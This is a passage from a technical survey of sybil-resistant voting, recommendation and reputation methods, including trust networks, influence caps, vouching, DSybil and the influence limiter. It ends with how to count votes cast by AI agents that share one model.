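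Grouping similar records doesn't stop a seller from gaining by splitting its data instead of copying them. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) groups near-identical records and calculates the value of each group instead of each seller. In a simulated market with eight sellers, one who used duplicates and several names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the Shapley value, but only 0.96 times with grouping. A seller who split its data among three names without duplicating any earned 1.60 times the honest payment, and 1.61 times with grouping. This ratio fell to 1 only when the calculation used information about who owned the accounts. Grouping records more loosely raised it to 1.84, because the method merged data from unrelated sellers.

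In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) offer a way to stop sellers from gaining by splitting their records across several names, without having to know who owns what. They calculate a Shapley value for each record and pay each seller the sum for its records, so the number of names doesn't change the total. This protects a fixed set of records, but a seller can still add duplicates, so Burnat and Davidson regard the two approaches as complementary.

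Another approach is to pay sellers according to the order in which their data appeared. In an experiment in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), such a method paid nothing for duplicates and did not reduce the original seller's payment. The market would need a reliable record of who had the data first, or someone who copied another seller's data and listed them first could collect the payment.

A payment rule that makes copying unprofitable does not remove copies from the data. Burnat and Davidson point out that duplicated records can still carry extra weight in the model if the buyer trains on everything the sellers submitted.

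## Can links of trust limit copied accounts?

A site that groups listings by supplier, or votes by voter, has to know who is behind each account. A social network offers some evidence. Anyone can open a hundred accounts and link them to one another, but linking them to real users usually requires those users' consent. An organiser who can see the links can therefore use rules that respond far more to votes. With only the ballots to go on, the rules that remain are close to lotteries.

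The simplest such rule uses only direct friends. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to watch a film, and the site shows her the median of her friends' ratings. A hundred copies of Omar's account have no effect unless she befriends them. Brill, Conitzer and colleagues point out in *False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks* (2016) that this rule is false-name-proof as long as nobody tricks her into accepting a fake friend. But unless a film is very popular, few or none of her friends will have rated it.

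### Asking friends of friends

People often ask friends for recommendations, and friends who have no opinion ask their own friends. *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems* (Andersen, Borgs and colleagues, 2008) models this as a network of one-way links, where a link from Nadia to Priya means that Nadia trusts Priya. Some members have voted for or against an item. Under the paper's majority-of-majorities rule, every other member adopts the majority view of the people she trusts.

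Suppose Nadia trusts Omar, Priya and Sam. Omar dislikes the film and Sam likes it. Priya hasn't seen it, but two of the three people she trusts like it, so she counts as liking it and the site recommends it to Nadia by 2 to 1. If one of the people Priya trusts opens 50 accounts, those accounts don't count, because Priya doesn't trust them. He could withhold his own vote and trust the 50 accounts, but they would decide only his position, which he could have stated directly.

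This rule counts a person twice if two of Nadia's friends trust him. It also works only if the network has no loops. If a group of members without opinions all trust one another, each could count as liking the film because the others do, even if everyone they trust outside the group dislikes it.

A random walk can handle loops. It starts at Nadia, follows one of her links at random, then follows one of that person's links, and stops at the first person who has voted. The site recommends the film if the walk is more likely to end at a supporter than at an opponent. Andersen and colleagues arrived at this rule by asking what properties a recommendation should have. They began with five:

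- **Symmetry:** renaming the members, or swapping "for" and "against", changes the recommendations only in the corresponding way.
- **Positive response:** if a member's recommendation is neutral, a new link to a supporter makes it positive.
- **Independence of irrelevant stuff:** a recommendation doesn't depend on people whom the member can't reach by following links, or on any links that start from a voter.
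- **Neighbourhood consensus:** if everyone whom a non-voter trusts is in favour, counting her as a supporter changes nobody else's recommendation.
- **Transitivity:** a member who trusts group A more than group B, and B more than C, trusts A more than C. Trusting A more than B means that A would prevail if the two groups voted on opposite sides.

No rule has all five properties, although any four are compatible. Transitivity is hard to reconcile with the third property, which makes a member's links irrelevant once she votes. Andersen and colleagues therefore replaced transitivity with two other conditions. One allows replacing links to a non-voter with links, in the right proportions, to the people she trusts. The other requires that duplicating all of a member's outgoing links have no effect. The random walk is the only rule that satisfies both conditions and the other four properties.

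The third property stops a voter from gaining by linking to copies of his account. The walk ends when it reaches Omar, so it never follows his links to other accounts. Personalised PageRank lacks this protection. It measures how often a walk from Nadia, with occasional restarts, visits each member, and the walk continues past voters. Omar could therefore collect more visits by linking his account to copies that link back to him. Andersen and colleagues found that personalised PageRank can be manipulated in this sense. They also found that under the random walk or majority of majorities, no group can win others over to its opinion by lying about its votes or changing its own links.

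### Weights that copies cannot reduce

Brill and colleagues consider networks of two-way friendships. The site first gives each voter a weight based only on the network and on who has voted, then uses the weighted median of the ratings as its recommendation. Under their "no harm" axiom, a person who creates extra accounts can't reduce any other voter's weight.

This is enough to make the recommendation false-name-proof. Suppose the weighted median is 3 and Omar, who rated the film 5, wants to raise it. The voters who gave 3 or less hold at least half the weight. Whatever accounts Omar creates, none of those voters loses weight, so they still hold at least half and the median can't rise above 3. The same argument applies in reverse to someone who wants a lower rating.

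The axiom is also necessary if voters can only like or dislike a film and the site shows the weighted share of likes. Suppose Omar could reduce Lena's weight by creating accounts. If Lena is the only voter who dislikes the film, the weight she loses must go to accounts that like it, so Omar gains if he likes the film.

The random walk satisfies the axiom. Every path that reaches Lena before any other voter passes only through people who haven't voted. Omar's extra accounts don't change those people's links, so each of these paths is as likely as before.

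However, the random walk can give two voters unequal weights when neither could be a copy of the other. Suppose Nadia has four friends. Omar has rated the film, and the other three haven't, but all three are friends of Lena, who has. Let p be the chance that the walk ends at Omar. It goes straight to him with probability 1/4. Otherwise it goes to one of the silent friends, and from there it is equally likely to continue to Lena or return to Nadia and start again. So

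p = 1/4 + (3/4)(1/2)p,

which gives Omar a weight of 2/5 and Lena 3/5. This isn't a fault if the weights should reflect how much Nadia trusts each voter, as Andersen and colleagues intended. Brill and colleagues instead want weights as equal as possible, which suits a fair vote or a set of independent estimates of the same fact.

### How LEGIT+ works

Their method, LEGIT+, starts from a simple test. One person could have invented an account only if removing that person would cut the account off from Nadia. An account is certifiably legitimate if it is Nadia's friend, or if it would stay connected to her whichever other single account the site removed. LEGIT+ then works as follows:

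1. List the certifiably legitimate accounts.
2. Drop any that haven't voted and have no voters behind them, meaning voters who would lose their connection to Nadia without that account.
3. Give each remaining account an equal share of the weight.
4. Let voters keep their shares. If an account hasn't voted, divide its share among the voters behind it by repeating the procedure with that account in Nadia's place.

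Suppose Nadia's friends are Omar, Priya and Sam, and only Omar has rated the film. Lena, a friend of both Priya and Sam, has also rated it, as have Ravi and Tess, whose only friend is Priya. The legitimate accounts are Omar, Priya, Sam and Lena. Sam gets no share because he has no voters behind him, so Omar, Priya and Lena each get a third. Priya's third goes to Ravi and Tess.

| Voter | Random walk | LEGIT+ |
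|---|---|---|
| Omar | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Lena | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ravi | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Tess | 1/9 | 1/6 |

If Ravi now opens 50 accounts that connect to the trust network only through him, they get no voting weight while he votes. If he lets them vote in his place, they share his 1/6 of the weight.

Real people can also end up with no weight. If Priya rates the film herself, she keeps the whole third, and Ravi and Tess get nothing. Brill and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any rule that satisfies the no harm axiom and treats accounts in equivalent positions alike. If such a rule gave Ravi a weight of 0.1 after Priya had voted, she could invent ten copies of everything behind her. Ravi would have to keep his 0.1, and each of his ten copies would have to get the same, which adds up to more than the total weight.

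### Why no single rule is best

Brill and colleagues call one set of weights more equal than another if its smallest weight is larger. If the smallest weights are tied, they compare the second smallest, and so on. They show that no rule satisfying the axiom gives the most equal weights on every network.

Suppose Nadia has only two friends, Omar and Priya. Omar has rated the film. Priya hasn't, but her friend Ravi has. LEGIT+ gives Omar and Ravi half each, whereas the random walk gives Omar 2/3 and Ravi 1/3. If instead Omar hasn't rated the film but two of his friends have, he could have invented them. A rule that guards against this and gave Ravi half in the first case must still give Ravi at least half, leaving at most a quarter each for Omar's friends. The random walk splits the weight more equally in this case, giving them 2/7 each and Ravi 3/7. No such rule can therefore give the most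 equal split in both cases.

LEGIT+ gives priority to small networks, where few people vote and each opinion matters more. If another rule that satisfies the axiom gives more equal weights on some network, that network contains a smaller one on which the weights from LEGIT+ are never less equal and sometimes more equal. No other rule in this family has that property.

LEGIT+ also did well on larger networks. Brill and colleagues tested it on 16 real networks with 23 to 26,475 members, choosing the voters at random. On all but two networks, its weights were more equal than those of the random walk in over 85% of simulations. The share of voters ignored was about 10 percentage points higher on average with the random walk, because the walk never continues past a voter it reaches. In a separate test, the votes were guesses about a yes-or-no fact, each more likely to be right than wrong. LEGIT+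 was more accurate in at least 70% of simulations on every network except a sample from Facebook, where the two methods were almost equally accurate.

### Capping the influence of each account

Most items on a large site also have very few ratings, a problem that trust networks don't solve. If nobody else has rated a video, a single account determines its median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore caps each account's influence. A scoring rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's ratings changes no item's score by more than L. Neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L.

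Their regularised median does. It chooses the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ<sub>n</sub>|,

where θ<sub>n</sub> is voter n's rating and the sum runs over everyone who rated the item. Each voter pulls the score towards their own rating with a force of 1, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L. One voter can therefore hold the score only at L, and k voters who agree can hold it at kL, up to the rating they gave.

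The table takes L = 0.1 and shows what happens when someone's accounts all rate a video 10, first when nobody else has rated it and then when 40 honest voters have rated it 1:

| Accounts reporting 10 | Median, no other ratings | Regularised median, no other ratings | Median, 40 ratings of 1 | Regularised median, 40 ratings of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
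| 50 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The cap slows an attacker down but doesn't limit the total effect, because 100 accounts can still raise an unrated video's score to 10. It also applies to honest voters, so if three people rate a new video 5, its score is only 0.3.

Ratings are also hard to combine because people use scales differently. Someone who has watched only excellent films may give the worst of them a low mark. The Mehestan algorithm corrects for this in four steps:

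1. Rescale each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare the gaps between a voter's ratings with the gaps in other people's ratings of the same items, and stretch or shrink the voter's scale to match.
3. Compare the levels in the same way, and shift the voter's ratings up or down.
4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted ratings for each item.

False ratings could distort other people's scales as well as the final score, so the second and third steps combine the comparisons using a mean that also limits each account's effect. Each separate limit is L/7, which keeps an account's overall effect on any score within L.

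Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers preferences that all voters share if enough people rate each item and every two voters have rated enough of the same items. A tighter cap makes recovery harder. For four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a cap of L = 0.1, the proof requires more than 1,280 voters per item. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, the same cap slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious.

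### Adding vouchers to the cap

A site has to limit the combined weight of one person's accounts, or that person can evade the cap by opening more. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, does this. Tournesol gives full trust to users whose e-mail address comes from a domain where a person can't easily get several addresses, such as that of the World Health Organization. Other users can gain trust if existing users vouch for them.

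A user with a trust of 1 who vouches for n accounts gives each 0.8/(5 + n). A single account would get 0.13, while a hundred would get less than 0.01 each, or 0.76 in total. The accounts can then vouch for others, but each step passes on at most 80% of the trust. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the whole system, no matter how many accounts are involved.

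Tournesol still gives accounts without trust some voting weight because its users asked for this. For each video, the voting weight that accounts get beyond their own trust can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who has compared that video.

These limits have a large effect on a video that nobody else has compared. Tournesol lets each unit of voting weight move a video's internal score by at most 0.1. Without the limits, 100 accounts with full votes could therefore move the score by up to 10, which the site would display as more than 99 on a scale from −100 to 100. With the limits, untrusted accounts can directly move it by only 0.2 in total, displayed as about 20, however many accounts there are. If a fully trusted user joins the scheme and vouches for the accounts, they can have at most 7.5 units of weight together and move the score by 0.75, displayed as 60,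 and adding more copies doesn't raise that limit.

By September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made more than 190,000 comparisons, so the method is practical. But users lose no trust by vouching, so an accomplice has little reason to refuse. Prost proposes that people who vouch for others should have to stake some of their own reputation, though nobody has yet built that system.

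### Where trust has to start

All these methods give someone a special position. Recommendations for Nadia start from Nadia, and Tournesol starts from users with approved addresses. This is necessary because, as Cheng and Friedman proved, no symmetric reputation function can withstand sybil accounts. Schonebeck, Snook and Yu (2016), in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, note that an attacker with enough accounts could build an exact replica of an entire network, and that no method could identify the original. A symmetric function would have to give each fake account in the replica the same reputation as the real member it imitates.

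A known starting point helps only if the fake accounts have few links to it. Several detection methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, assume that attackers can form only a few links to honest users. This leaves a bottleneck between a large group of fake accounts and the rest of the network, which the methods detect. Under SybilLimit, the number of fake accounts an attacker can have accepted per link grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

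Schonebeck and colleagues argue that attackers do get links to real users. They cite a 2014 study of Renren, a Chinese social network, which found many fake accounts that had few links to one another but many to real users. Attackers could get software that looked for people likely to accept a friend request, such as those who already had very many friends. In simulations on a real network, the methods that look for a bottleneck did badly against such attacks.

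LEGIT+ is also vulnerable. Brill and colleagues assume that one person acts alone and doesn't change her links with real users, because influencing recommendations is rarely worth the trouble. But if Priya and Sam both accept friend requests from the same ten fake accounts, removing either friend no longer cuts the accounts off from Nadia. LEGIT+ then treats all ten as legitimate and gives them 10/13 of the weight, or 77%. The random walk gives them 54%, and can never give them more than two thirds, the share of first steps that lead to Priya or Sam. LEGIT+ gives more equal weights when links are hard to get, but it doesn't limit the fake accounts' share in this way when links are easy to get.

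Links of trust may now be easier to win than in 2014. De Toni and colleagues noted in their flagging study that engagement from real users is cheap to buy, and accounts run by language models could talk to people before asking them for a link. But engaging with a profile is a weaker sign of trust than vouching for its owner, so a site that asks users to vouch for each other may be harder to deceive than one that counts followers.

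### Trusting only the core of a network

Schonebeck and colleagues propose a defence that allows attackers unlimited links to gullible users. They assume that a random share ρ of honest users will accept anyone and that the rest never accept a fake account. They also assume that the network has a hidden map, on which people with similar locations, incomes or views are close together. People who are close on this map are friends with probability p. A real user is therefore friends with roughly a share p of the people nearby, whereas a fake account can befriend only the gullible ones, roughly a share ρ. If ρ is sufficiently below p, the defence can use this difference to detect the fakes.

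The method starts in a dense region of the map, accepts accounts that have enough friends there, and expands outwards. It repeats this from many starting points, because some regions may already contain fake accounts. It produces a list of accounts that are very likely to be real, but leaves many honest users with few friends unclassified.

A list of accounts accepted through links of trust may be short. In a sample of 4,039 Facebook users, about 34% were in a core where members knew at least 10% of the people near them, and 19% were in one where they knew at least 20%. On Epinions, a review site, only about 2% were in a core where members knew at least 5%. A recommender might manage with ratings from a fifth of its users if they were typical of the rest, but people with few friends may have different tastes. A site could hardly use such a list to decide who may vote, because it would exclude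 too many users.

The basic method also works only if the number of fake accounts the attacker can create is limited. Schonebeck and colleagues can drop that limit if the site knows one user who is certain to be trustworthy, but the share of gullible users, ρ, must then be below p³, where p is the share of nearby people each user knows. If p is 20%, less than 0.8% of users can be gullible, instead of nearly 20%.

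Sites can also look at behaviour, such as what an account clicks on or how many of its friend requests people reject. Schonebeck and colleagues say that such signals bring large practical benefits, but that many work only while attackers don't know enough about honest users to imitate them.

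## Can a record of past accuracy limit copied accounts?

An attacker who knows how honest users behave can make fake accounts imitate their clicks and friendships. A record of ratings that helped a site predict what Nadia likes is harder to fake, because the accounts must first provide useful ratings. Some recommenders therefore give a new account almost no influence and increase it only when the account improves predictions that the site can later check against Nadia's own ratings. Van Roy and Yan's linear methods also learn from a user's ratings, but their bound depends on the attackers' share of the data. The methods below keep a separate record for each account.

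### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, borrow an idea from prediction markets, where traders profit by moving the price towards the truth and lose by moving it away. Their influence limiter gives every account a reputation R and takes ratings in the order they arrive. Let q be the running prediction, from 0 to 1, that Nadia will like a film. Let s be what the recommender would predict if it took the next rating at face value. The limiter moves the prediction only part of the way, to

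(1 − w)q + ws,

where w is R or 1, whichever is smaller. Nadia then watches the film, and y is 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. The account's new reputation is

R + w[(y − q)² − (y − s)²].

The bracketed term is the squared error before the rating minus the squared error after it, so an account gains reputation if its rating reduced the error.

An account can lose at most w at a time, and w is never more than R, so its reputation can't fall below zero. It also can't gain more reputation than it deserves, because the squared error of the mixed prediction is at most the weighted average of the squared errors of q and s. The harm an account does, minus the help it gives, therefore can't exceed its starting reputation. If every account starts with a reputation of c/n, then n sybil accounts can do at most c net damage in total.

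Suppose a site wants to limit the damage from 1,000 accounts to c = 1, so each starts with a reputation of 0.001. The accounts all praise three bad films in turn. Based on honest ratings, Nadia's estimated chance of liking each film is 0.2, and each fake rating would raise that estimate to 1 if the site took it at face value. Nadia watches all three films and dislikes them.

| Film | Combined reputation of the accounts | Prediction without them | Prediction with them |
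|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The accounts add about 0.58 to the total squared error, which is within the limit of 1, and then have almost no influence left. But most of the added error is in the prediction for the first film, which may be the only film a distributor wants to promote. With c = 0.1, that prediction would rise only to 0.28. The limit also applies separately to each user, or to each group of users who see the same recommendations, so the accounts can still distort Omar's recommendations after losing their influence on Nadia's.

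### What honest newcomers pay

An honest newcomer also starts with a reputation of 0.001. Suppose each of her ratings, taken at face value, would improve a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 for a film that Nadia goes on to like. The squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.01, so the newcomer's reputation would grow by 24% per film and pass 1 after 33 films. Over those films, Nadia would get only about a fifth of the improvement the ratings could have brought. For the same protection against a million accounts, the newcomer would need 65 films.

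Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) information from each genuine rater, measured as extra prediction error over everything she rates. They also prove that no recommender with the same robustness can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their proof uses accounts that rate at random. If 1,000 accounts toss a coin for every film, about one will be right on all of the first ten, and if a million do, about one will be right on all of the first 20. Until a newcomer has a longer record than that, the site can't tell her from a lucky guesser. If n has no limit, no record is long enough to rule out luck, so a recommender that is robust against any number of sybil accounts must ignore everyone's ratings.

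The loss falls on newcomers because it doesn't keep growing with each rating. Someone who rates hundreds of Nadia's films is barely affected, but someone who rates ten and leaves has contributed almost nothing. Accuracy alone doesn't earn reputation. A latecomer gains very little by agreeing with earlier raters who have already brought the prediction close to the truth.

Other reputation systems face a similar problem. Prost cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that when people can easily get new pseudonyms, a community has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. They propose free pseudonyms that owners can't replace, but then someone has to make sure that each person gets only one.

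### How DSybil faces an unlimited number of accounts

In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by making assumptions about honest users. They thought network-based defences were too weak, because often only 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on an item, so a few fake accounts can outvote those who do.

DSybil handles items, such as news stories, that a given user would find either good or bad. It assumes that some honest users, called guides, share that user's taste and seldom vote for anything the user would dislike. It also assumes that a few guides together vote for much of what the user would like. DSybil has no list of the guides. The number of sybil accounts can grow without limit over time, but at most M of them can vote for any one story.

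All accounts start with zero trust, and all votes are positive. For each recommendation, DSybil does the following:

1. Add up the trust of each story's voters. If any story has a total of at least 1, recommend one of those stories. Otherwise, pick a story at random.
2. If Nadia likes a story whose total was below 1, divide 0.5 of trust among its voters who had none, then double the trust of all its voters.
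3. If Nadia dislikes the story, halve the trust of all its voters.

If she likes a story whose total was already 1 or more, nobody gains trust. Without this rule, M sybil accounts could vote for popular stories that Nadia would have seen anyway until each account had a trust of 1. Each could then push one bad story over the threshold on its own, for M bad recommendations in all. However, attackers can exploit the rule by piling votes onto a good story to stop the guides from gaining trust.

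Let D be the smallest number of guides who together voted for a share f of the good stories, p the share of stories that are good, and W the largest number of honest votes on any story. The expected number of bad recommendations is then at most

((1 + 2p)/(pf)) × D × log<sub>2</sub>(4(W + M)),

with the logarithm rounded up. Every time Nadia likes a story that one of the D guides voted for and that was below the threshold, that guide's trust doubles. This can happen only a limited number of times before the guide's vote is enough by itself. Sybil accounts gain trust only from stories that Nadia likes and that are below the threshold, and they lose at least 0.5 whenever they push a bad one over it.

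Suppose half of all stories are good, five guides cover 60% of the good ones, and no story has more than about 30,000 honest votes. Nadia then receives at most about 730 bad recommendations over her whole time on the site if a million sybil accounts can vote for each story, and at most about 1,200 if ten billion can. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make this limit grow more slowly than in proportion to D log M.

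One proposal for limiting how many votes an attacker can cast for a story is that a site with an extreme number of votes should make each account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes.

### The test on Digg

Yu and colleagues analyzed a year of votes on the news site Digg, which covered 36,103 stories and almost 500,000 users. They assumed that 1% of users shared the taste of an imaginary reader. Fewer than five of those users were enough to cover 60% of the stories, because a small number of people cast a very large share of the votes. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240. The result barely changed after the researchers removed the 100 most active voters.

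An imaginary reader used DSybil to choose 20 stories a day from 100 good ones and 100 bad ones. If each story could receive ten billion sybil votes, compared with an average of 1,239 honest ones, at most about 12% of her recommendations would be bad. Half would be bad if she picked at random. The 12% limit would fall to 6% if she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if she had used it for a month.

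These percentages are upper limits that the researchers calculated from their theorem. The data support the claim that a few active voters cover most stories, but they are weaker evidence about taste. Digg's data contained no negative votes, so the researchers treated every real story as good and invented the bad ones. They also chose the guides at random instead of finding people who agreed with one another. Someone with very unusual taste may have no guides, in which case DSybil can't help her. DSybil also doesn't suit sites such as Netflix or Amazon, where users expect finer distinctions than good or bad.

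### A guarantee for every group at once

DSybil makes its recommendations from one user's point of view. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) instead gives a guarantee to every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. For example, horror fans and people who hate horror can use the same system without anyone having to identify either group.

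In each round, someone proposes that a user try an item, and the protocol decides whether she should. Her payoff lies between −ρ and ρ. Now take any group H of honest users together with the items they like on average. Let OPT be the total payoff if the users in H had accepted every proposed item in H and no others. After T rounds with N users and items in the system, the group's expected payoff is at least

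OPT − Cρ(NT²)<sup>1/3</sup>,

where C is a constant. The protocol never needs to know H, so the inequality holds for horror fans with horror films and for their opponents with comedies.

The protocol stores a probability for every pair of user and item. Each probability starts at 1, so newcomers are trusted from the beginning, unlike under the influence limiter. After each round, a learning algorithm raises some probabilities and lowers others. If the horror fans were doing much worse than OPT, they would have been helped by a fixed adjustment that raised the probabilities within their group and lowered those between its users and items outside it. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have done much better than the ones it made. The same argument applies to every other group, so no group can be doing much worse than its own OPT.

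Christiano contrasts this with earlier work on sybil accounts, in which a user must get useful feedback from the same source many times. His protocol can connect two people through a long chain of others, which matters if Nadia rarely rates the same films as anyone else, but it limits the damage per sybil account less tightly. If a share α of the system belongs to the group and there have been k rounds for every user and item, the average shortfall per member is at most ρk<sup>2/3</sup>/α, ignoring a constant factor. Per round, this bound shrinks only with the cube root of k. If an attacker doubles N by adding fake accounts, α halves, and the group needs eight times as many rounds per member for the same guarantee per round.

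Christiano says that his bounds are too loose to discourage someone who can create many accounts. He suggests asking each new user for a deposit that covers any harm they might do, refunded if all goes well. He also estimates that a version of the protocol for exchanging favours might need tens of thousands of interactions per user, though a tighter analysis could reduce this to hundreds. Because the protocol only accepts or rejects proposals, Nadia can use it to decide whether a film is worth watching, but not to find which of 100 good films she would like best.

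### Earning influence in order to misuse it

A patient attacker can build a good record before starting to lie. Under the influence limiter, an account that gives the 33 helpful ratings in the earlier example has a reputation of about 1.21. It can then raise a bad film's prediction from 0.2 to 1, which lowers the account's reputation by 0.96. Resnick and Sami allow for this because they limit net damage, and the account has still done Nadia more good than harm.

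That calculation compares each rating with the prediction just before it arrived, not with what would have happened without the attacker. Yu and colleagues point out that when early raters get the most credit, sybil accounts can rush to vote for an item that honest users are about to support. Getting the same opinion slightly earlier doesn't help Nadia in the end, but it gives the accounts reputation they can use to harm her. The limiter's guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An account might submit ratings that cause the recommender to interpret later ones incorrectly, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

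DSybil's guarantee covers accounts that behave well and then cheat, because it holds for any strategy as long as the assumptions about guides and M are true. In one simulation, sybil accounts voted for good stories for five days and bad ones on the sixth, and the loss stayed below the theoretical limit. Christiano's guarantee also holds whatever the dishonest users do, but the total damage it permits grows with the number of rounds.

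### Who checks the record?

All these methods rely on feedback from the people they protect. If Nadia rates only one in ten of the films she watches, the newcomer who needed 33 shared films has to wait until she has watched about 330. Accounts that praise a film lose nothing if she never watches it or watches it without reacting. Clicks and viewing time could fill some of the gaps, though less reliably.

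A user's own feedback is hard for an attacker to fake. But if a site pools the verdicts of many users to build records faster, sybil accounts can join the pool and confirm one another's ratings. Resnick and Sami list how to combine evidence from several users safely as an open problem. A single shared record would also punish honest people for unusual tastes, because a rating that misleads one user may be right for another. An election may have no later event that shows who voted correctly, as when a club votes on its monthly fee.

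In some recent designs for networks of AI agents, accounts still earn influence, but others judge their contributions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base where new identities start with a minimum weight and earn more when panels approve their contributions. Since the minimum doesn't shrink as the number of accounts grows, enough new accounts can outweigh established ones. Under the influence limiter, the operator instead chooses the starting weight with a particular number of sybil accounts in mind. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that a waiting period is a weak barrier against patient adversaries.

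*Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network in which AI models answer questions and rank one another's answers. If a model's rankings are poor for long enough, its reputation drops to zero and stays there until it passes a new test against known answers. This check is sensible where correct answers exist, but it can't determine which film someone would prefer.

Records of use are easier to fake than records of accuracy. *Anduin* (2026) examines simple ways to rank providers in a marketplace for AI agents, none of which measure whether real customers were satisfied. If the smallest possible payment is one cent, an attacker can add 1,000 customers for $10 by having 1,000 fake buyers each pay the attacker's service once. Counting only buyers who share a provider with the user raises the cost to $20, since each fake buyer must also pay that provider. Weighting those buyers by how much they spend lowers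 the cost to two cents, because one fake buyer can make a tiny payment to the shared provider and a large one to the attacker, who gets the money back.

*Internet 3.0* (2025) ranks agents by both their usage and their measured competence, so a group of colluding agents can't take over the whole ranking just by using one another. This protection depends on how accurately competence is measured, and the group may still take over most of the ranking.

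Prost proposes a system for scientific publishing that ranks authors by the lowest of several signals, so inflating one signal does not raise an author's rank while another stays low. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation, but the ranking of honest authors matched the quality of their work less closely. Reviewers stake reputation on their assessments and lose it if later evidence contradicts them, but in the simulations the evidence needed to settle a criticism was seldom available, so most criticisms remained unresolved.

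## How should agents built from one model be counted?

Reputations and vouching links belong to accounts, and an AI agent can run an account as easily as a person can. A thousand agents may serve one principal or a thousand, and all of them may run on the same model. Suppose seven neighbours let agents vote for them on what to build in a shared garden:

| Principals | Model | Agents | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
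| Ruth | W | 8 | pond |
| Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev | X | 1 each | swing |
| Eve | Y | 1 | bench |
| Tom | Z | 1 | bench |

If each agent gets one vote, the pond wins with eight votes. If each model gets one, the bench wins with two. If each principal gets one, the swing wins with four.

Ruth's eight agents all serve her interests, so if the neighbours take them for eight people, they are sybil accounts, whether they run on one model or eight. The results on duplicated and split inputs then apply to her in full.

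Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each have their own interests, so they count as four voters even if they use the same model, just as they would if they hired the same lawyer. Anonymity works as intended here, and there are still four votes to count if a single agent casts all four ballots. The theorems about lying and abstaining apply to the four principals, since they are the ones who gain or lose.

The neighbours might also ask the agents whether the ground can hold a pond. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish votes that settle questions of fact from votes that combine preferences. On a question of fact, nobody's interests need representing, and a vote is useful only for the evidence it adds. Ruth's eight agents may all make the same mistake, but so may the four agents that serve four different people. Counting principals is therefore no better than counting agents, because the evidence the votes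 add depends on how independent the agents' errors are.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The usual argument for settling facts by vote is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. In the version given in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), an odd number of voters choose between two answers. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and they err independently. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches 1.

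This happens because the share of correct votes settles near p in a large group, and p is more than half. If p is 0.7, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 92% of the time with 11. The effect reverses when p is below one half. If p is 0.3, a majority vote among 11 voters is right only 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single voter.

According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the probability that the majority is right can still approach 1 when voters differ in accuracy, provided they do better than chance on average. Independence is harder to relax. It means that, once the true answer is fixed, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

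Independence has a large effect on what a lopsided vote tells us. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before they vote, their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If they split 8 to 6, the chance is only 84.5%. For a margin of d votes it is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>d</sup>),

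so a vote of 8 to 6 is exactly as good as a vote of 2 to 0. A unanimous vote of 14 would be right more than 99.99% of the time. But if the 14 advisers are copies that always give the same answer, unanimity is certain whatever the truth is, and the chance stays at 70%.

### The effective number of agents

Most real groups fall between these extremes. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, such as the depth of the clay under the garden. Each estimate has variance v, and each pair has correlation c. The variance of their average is

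(1/n²)(nv + n(n − 1)cv) = v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

The first term in the brackets comes from the n estimates and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. An average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

| Agents | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
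| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

When c is 0.5, a hundred or even a thousand agents count as only about two independent ones, because m can never exceed 1/c. The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble one another. It covers only the scatter of the agents' estimates, not errors they all share. If every agent overestimates the depth by a metre, the average will too, even if the rest of their errors are independent.

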